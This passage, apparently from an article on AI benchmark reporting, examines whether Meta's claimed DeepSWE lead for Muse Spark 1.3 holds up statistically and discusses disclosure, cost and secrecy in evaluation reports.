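Meta describes Muse Spark's coding as competitive, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios much the same. The stronger claim, that Muse Spark is the best, comes from its first place in the row. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) presented Meta's comparison as a third-party leaderboard result, which the publisher later corrected.

According to Tenten, Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 itself and took its rivals' scores from the public leaderboard. On 4 September the leaderboard showed 74% for Opus 5 and 73% for Sol, and did not list Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI's table lists the same two models at 73.7% and 72.7%, so the zeros after the decimal point in Meta's table probably come from rounding. Using OpenAI's figures, Muse's lead over Opus 5 is 1.7 points instead of 1.4.

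Tenten found no error range for Muse's score of 75.4%, but the score can't come from a single run of all 113 tasks, because 85 successes would give 75.2% and 86 would give 76.1%. Meta must have averaged several runs or left some attempts out of the score. Four full runs with 341 successes out of 452 attempts would give 75.4%.

All three leading models ran in mini-swe-agent at maximum effort, so the comparison is much fairer than most in the launch tables. Time limits, retries and sampling settings could still differ between Meta's run and the leaderboard's. Customers could not use Muse's maximum setting at launch because Meta was still testing its safety.

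The rivals' baseline scores come from the leaderboard, so there is no sign that Meta understated them. But the row omits Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the leaderboard listed at 74%, the same score as Opus 5.

Anthropic's results give a rough idea of how much two teams' scores can differ for the same model in the same harness. On the two Terminal-Bench tests, its scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 differed from those on the public leaderboards by 0.5, 2.5, 1.0 and 3.3 points. Muse's lead of 1.4 or 1.7 points falls within that range and amounts to fewer than two of the 113 tasks. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 20% of tasks, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about 8 points for single runs. Averaging several runs would reduce this margin, but probably not enough to establish so small a lead.

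The row supports at most this claim about rivals: "In Meta's own test in September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 at maximum effort scored about as well on DeepSWE v1.1 as the best models on the public leaderboard." Meta's written claim was close to this. The row also supports a large improvement over Muse Spark 1.2, since 20 points is far more than chance would explain, though some of the gain may come from the higher effort setting.

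Later DeepSWE scores need the same care. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, notes that Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro in Claude Code instead of mini-swe-agent. Anthropic reported 74.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, again without naming the harness.

### Costs, secrets and empty checklists

Full reporting can take a lot of computing time. FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, has 34 tasks and runs each model five times on every task. The strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours on a task, so one model may need about 3,400 hours of running time. Few outsiders could repeat that. Publishing the stored outputs takes far less time and at least lets others check the scoring. Small reruns also help, mainly for finding faults in a setup. Harbor gives instructions for running a fixed random sample of ten DeepSWE tasks, but a score of 75% on ten tasks has a margin of error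 of about 27 points.

Developers may also want to protect a harness or system prompt that gives them a commercial advantage. They can still disclose the tools, limits and number of configurations tried, and let an outside evaluator run the system. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a way to do this that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the test questions from Google. This makes it harder to train on the test, but readers still need to know how much tuning each model received.

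Some outputs are too dangerous to publish. During one hacking test, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. Releasing the full transcripts before the flaws were fixed would have helped attackers. A developer can normally publish the budget, the number of attempts and a list of passes and failures, and show the transcripts only to vetted reviewers. Secrecy is harder to justify for ordinary internal benchmarks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported a gain from 68.5% to 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing its tasks or giving any other company's score.

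A developer can also complete a checklist accurately and still run an unfair comparison. OpenAI disclosed in its FrontierCode footnote exactly what extra instructions Astra had received, but Fable 5.1 still did not receive them. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that VERSIO-AI can't show whether undisclosed details would have changed a result. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make disclosure a condition of grants. Journals would have to check whether the disclosed comparison is fair as well as whether the checklist is complete. If a paper lists 50 configurations for the authors' own model and one for its rival, the editor should ask for more work on the rival or a narrower claim.
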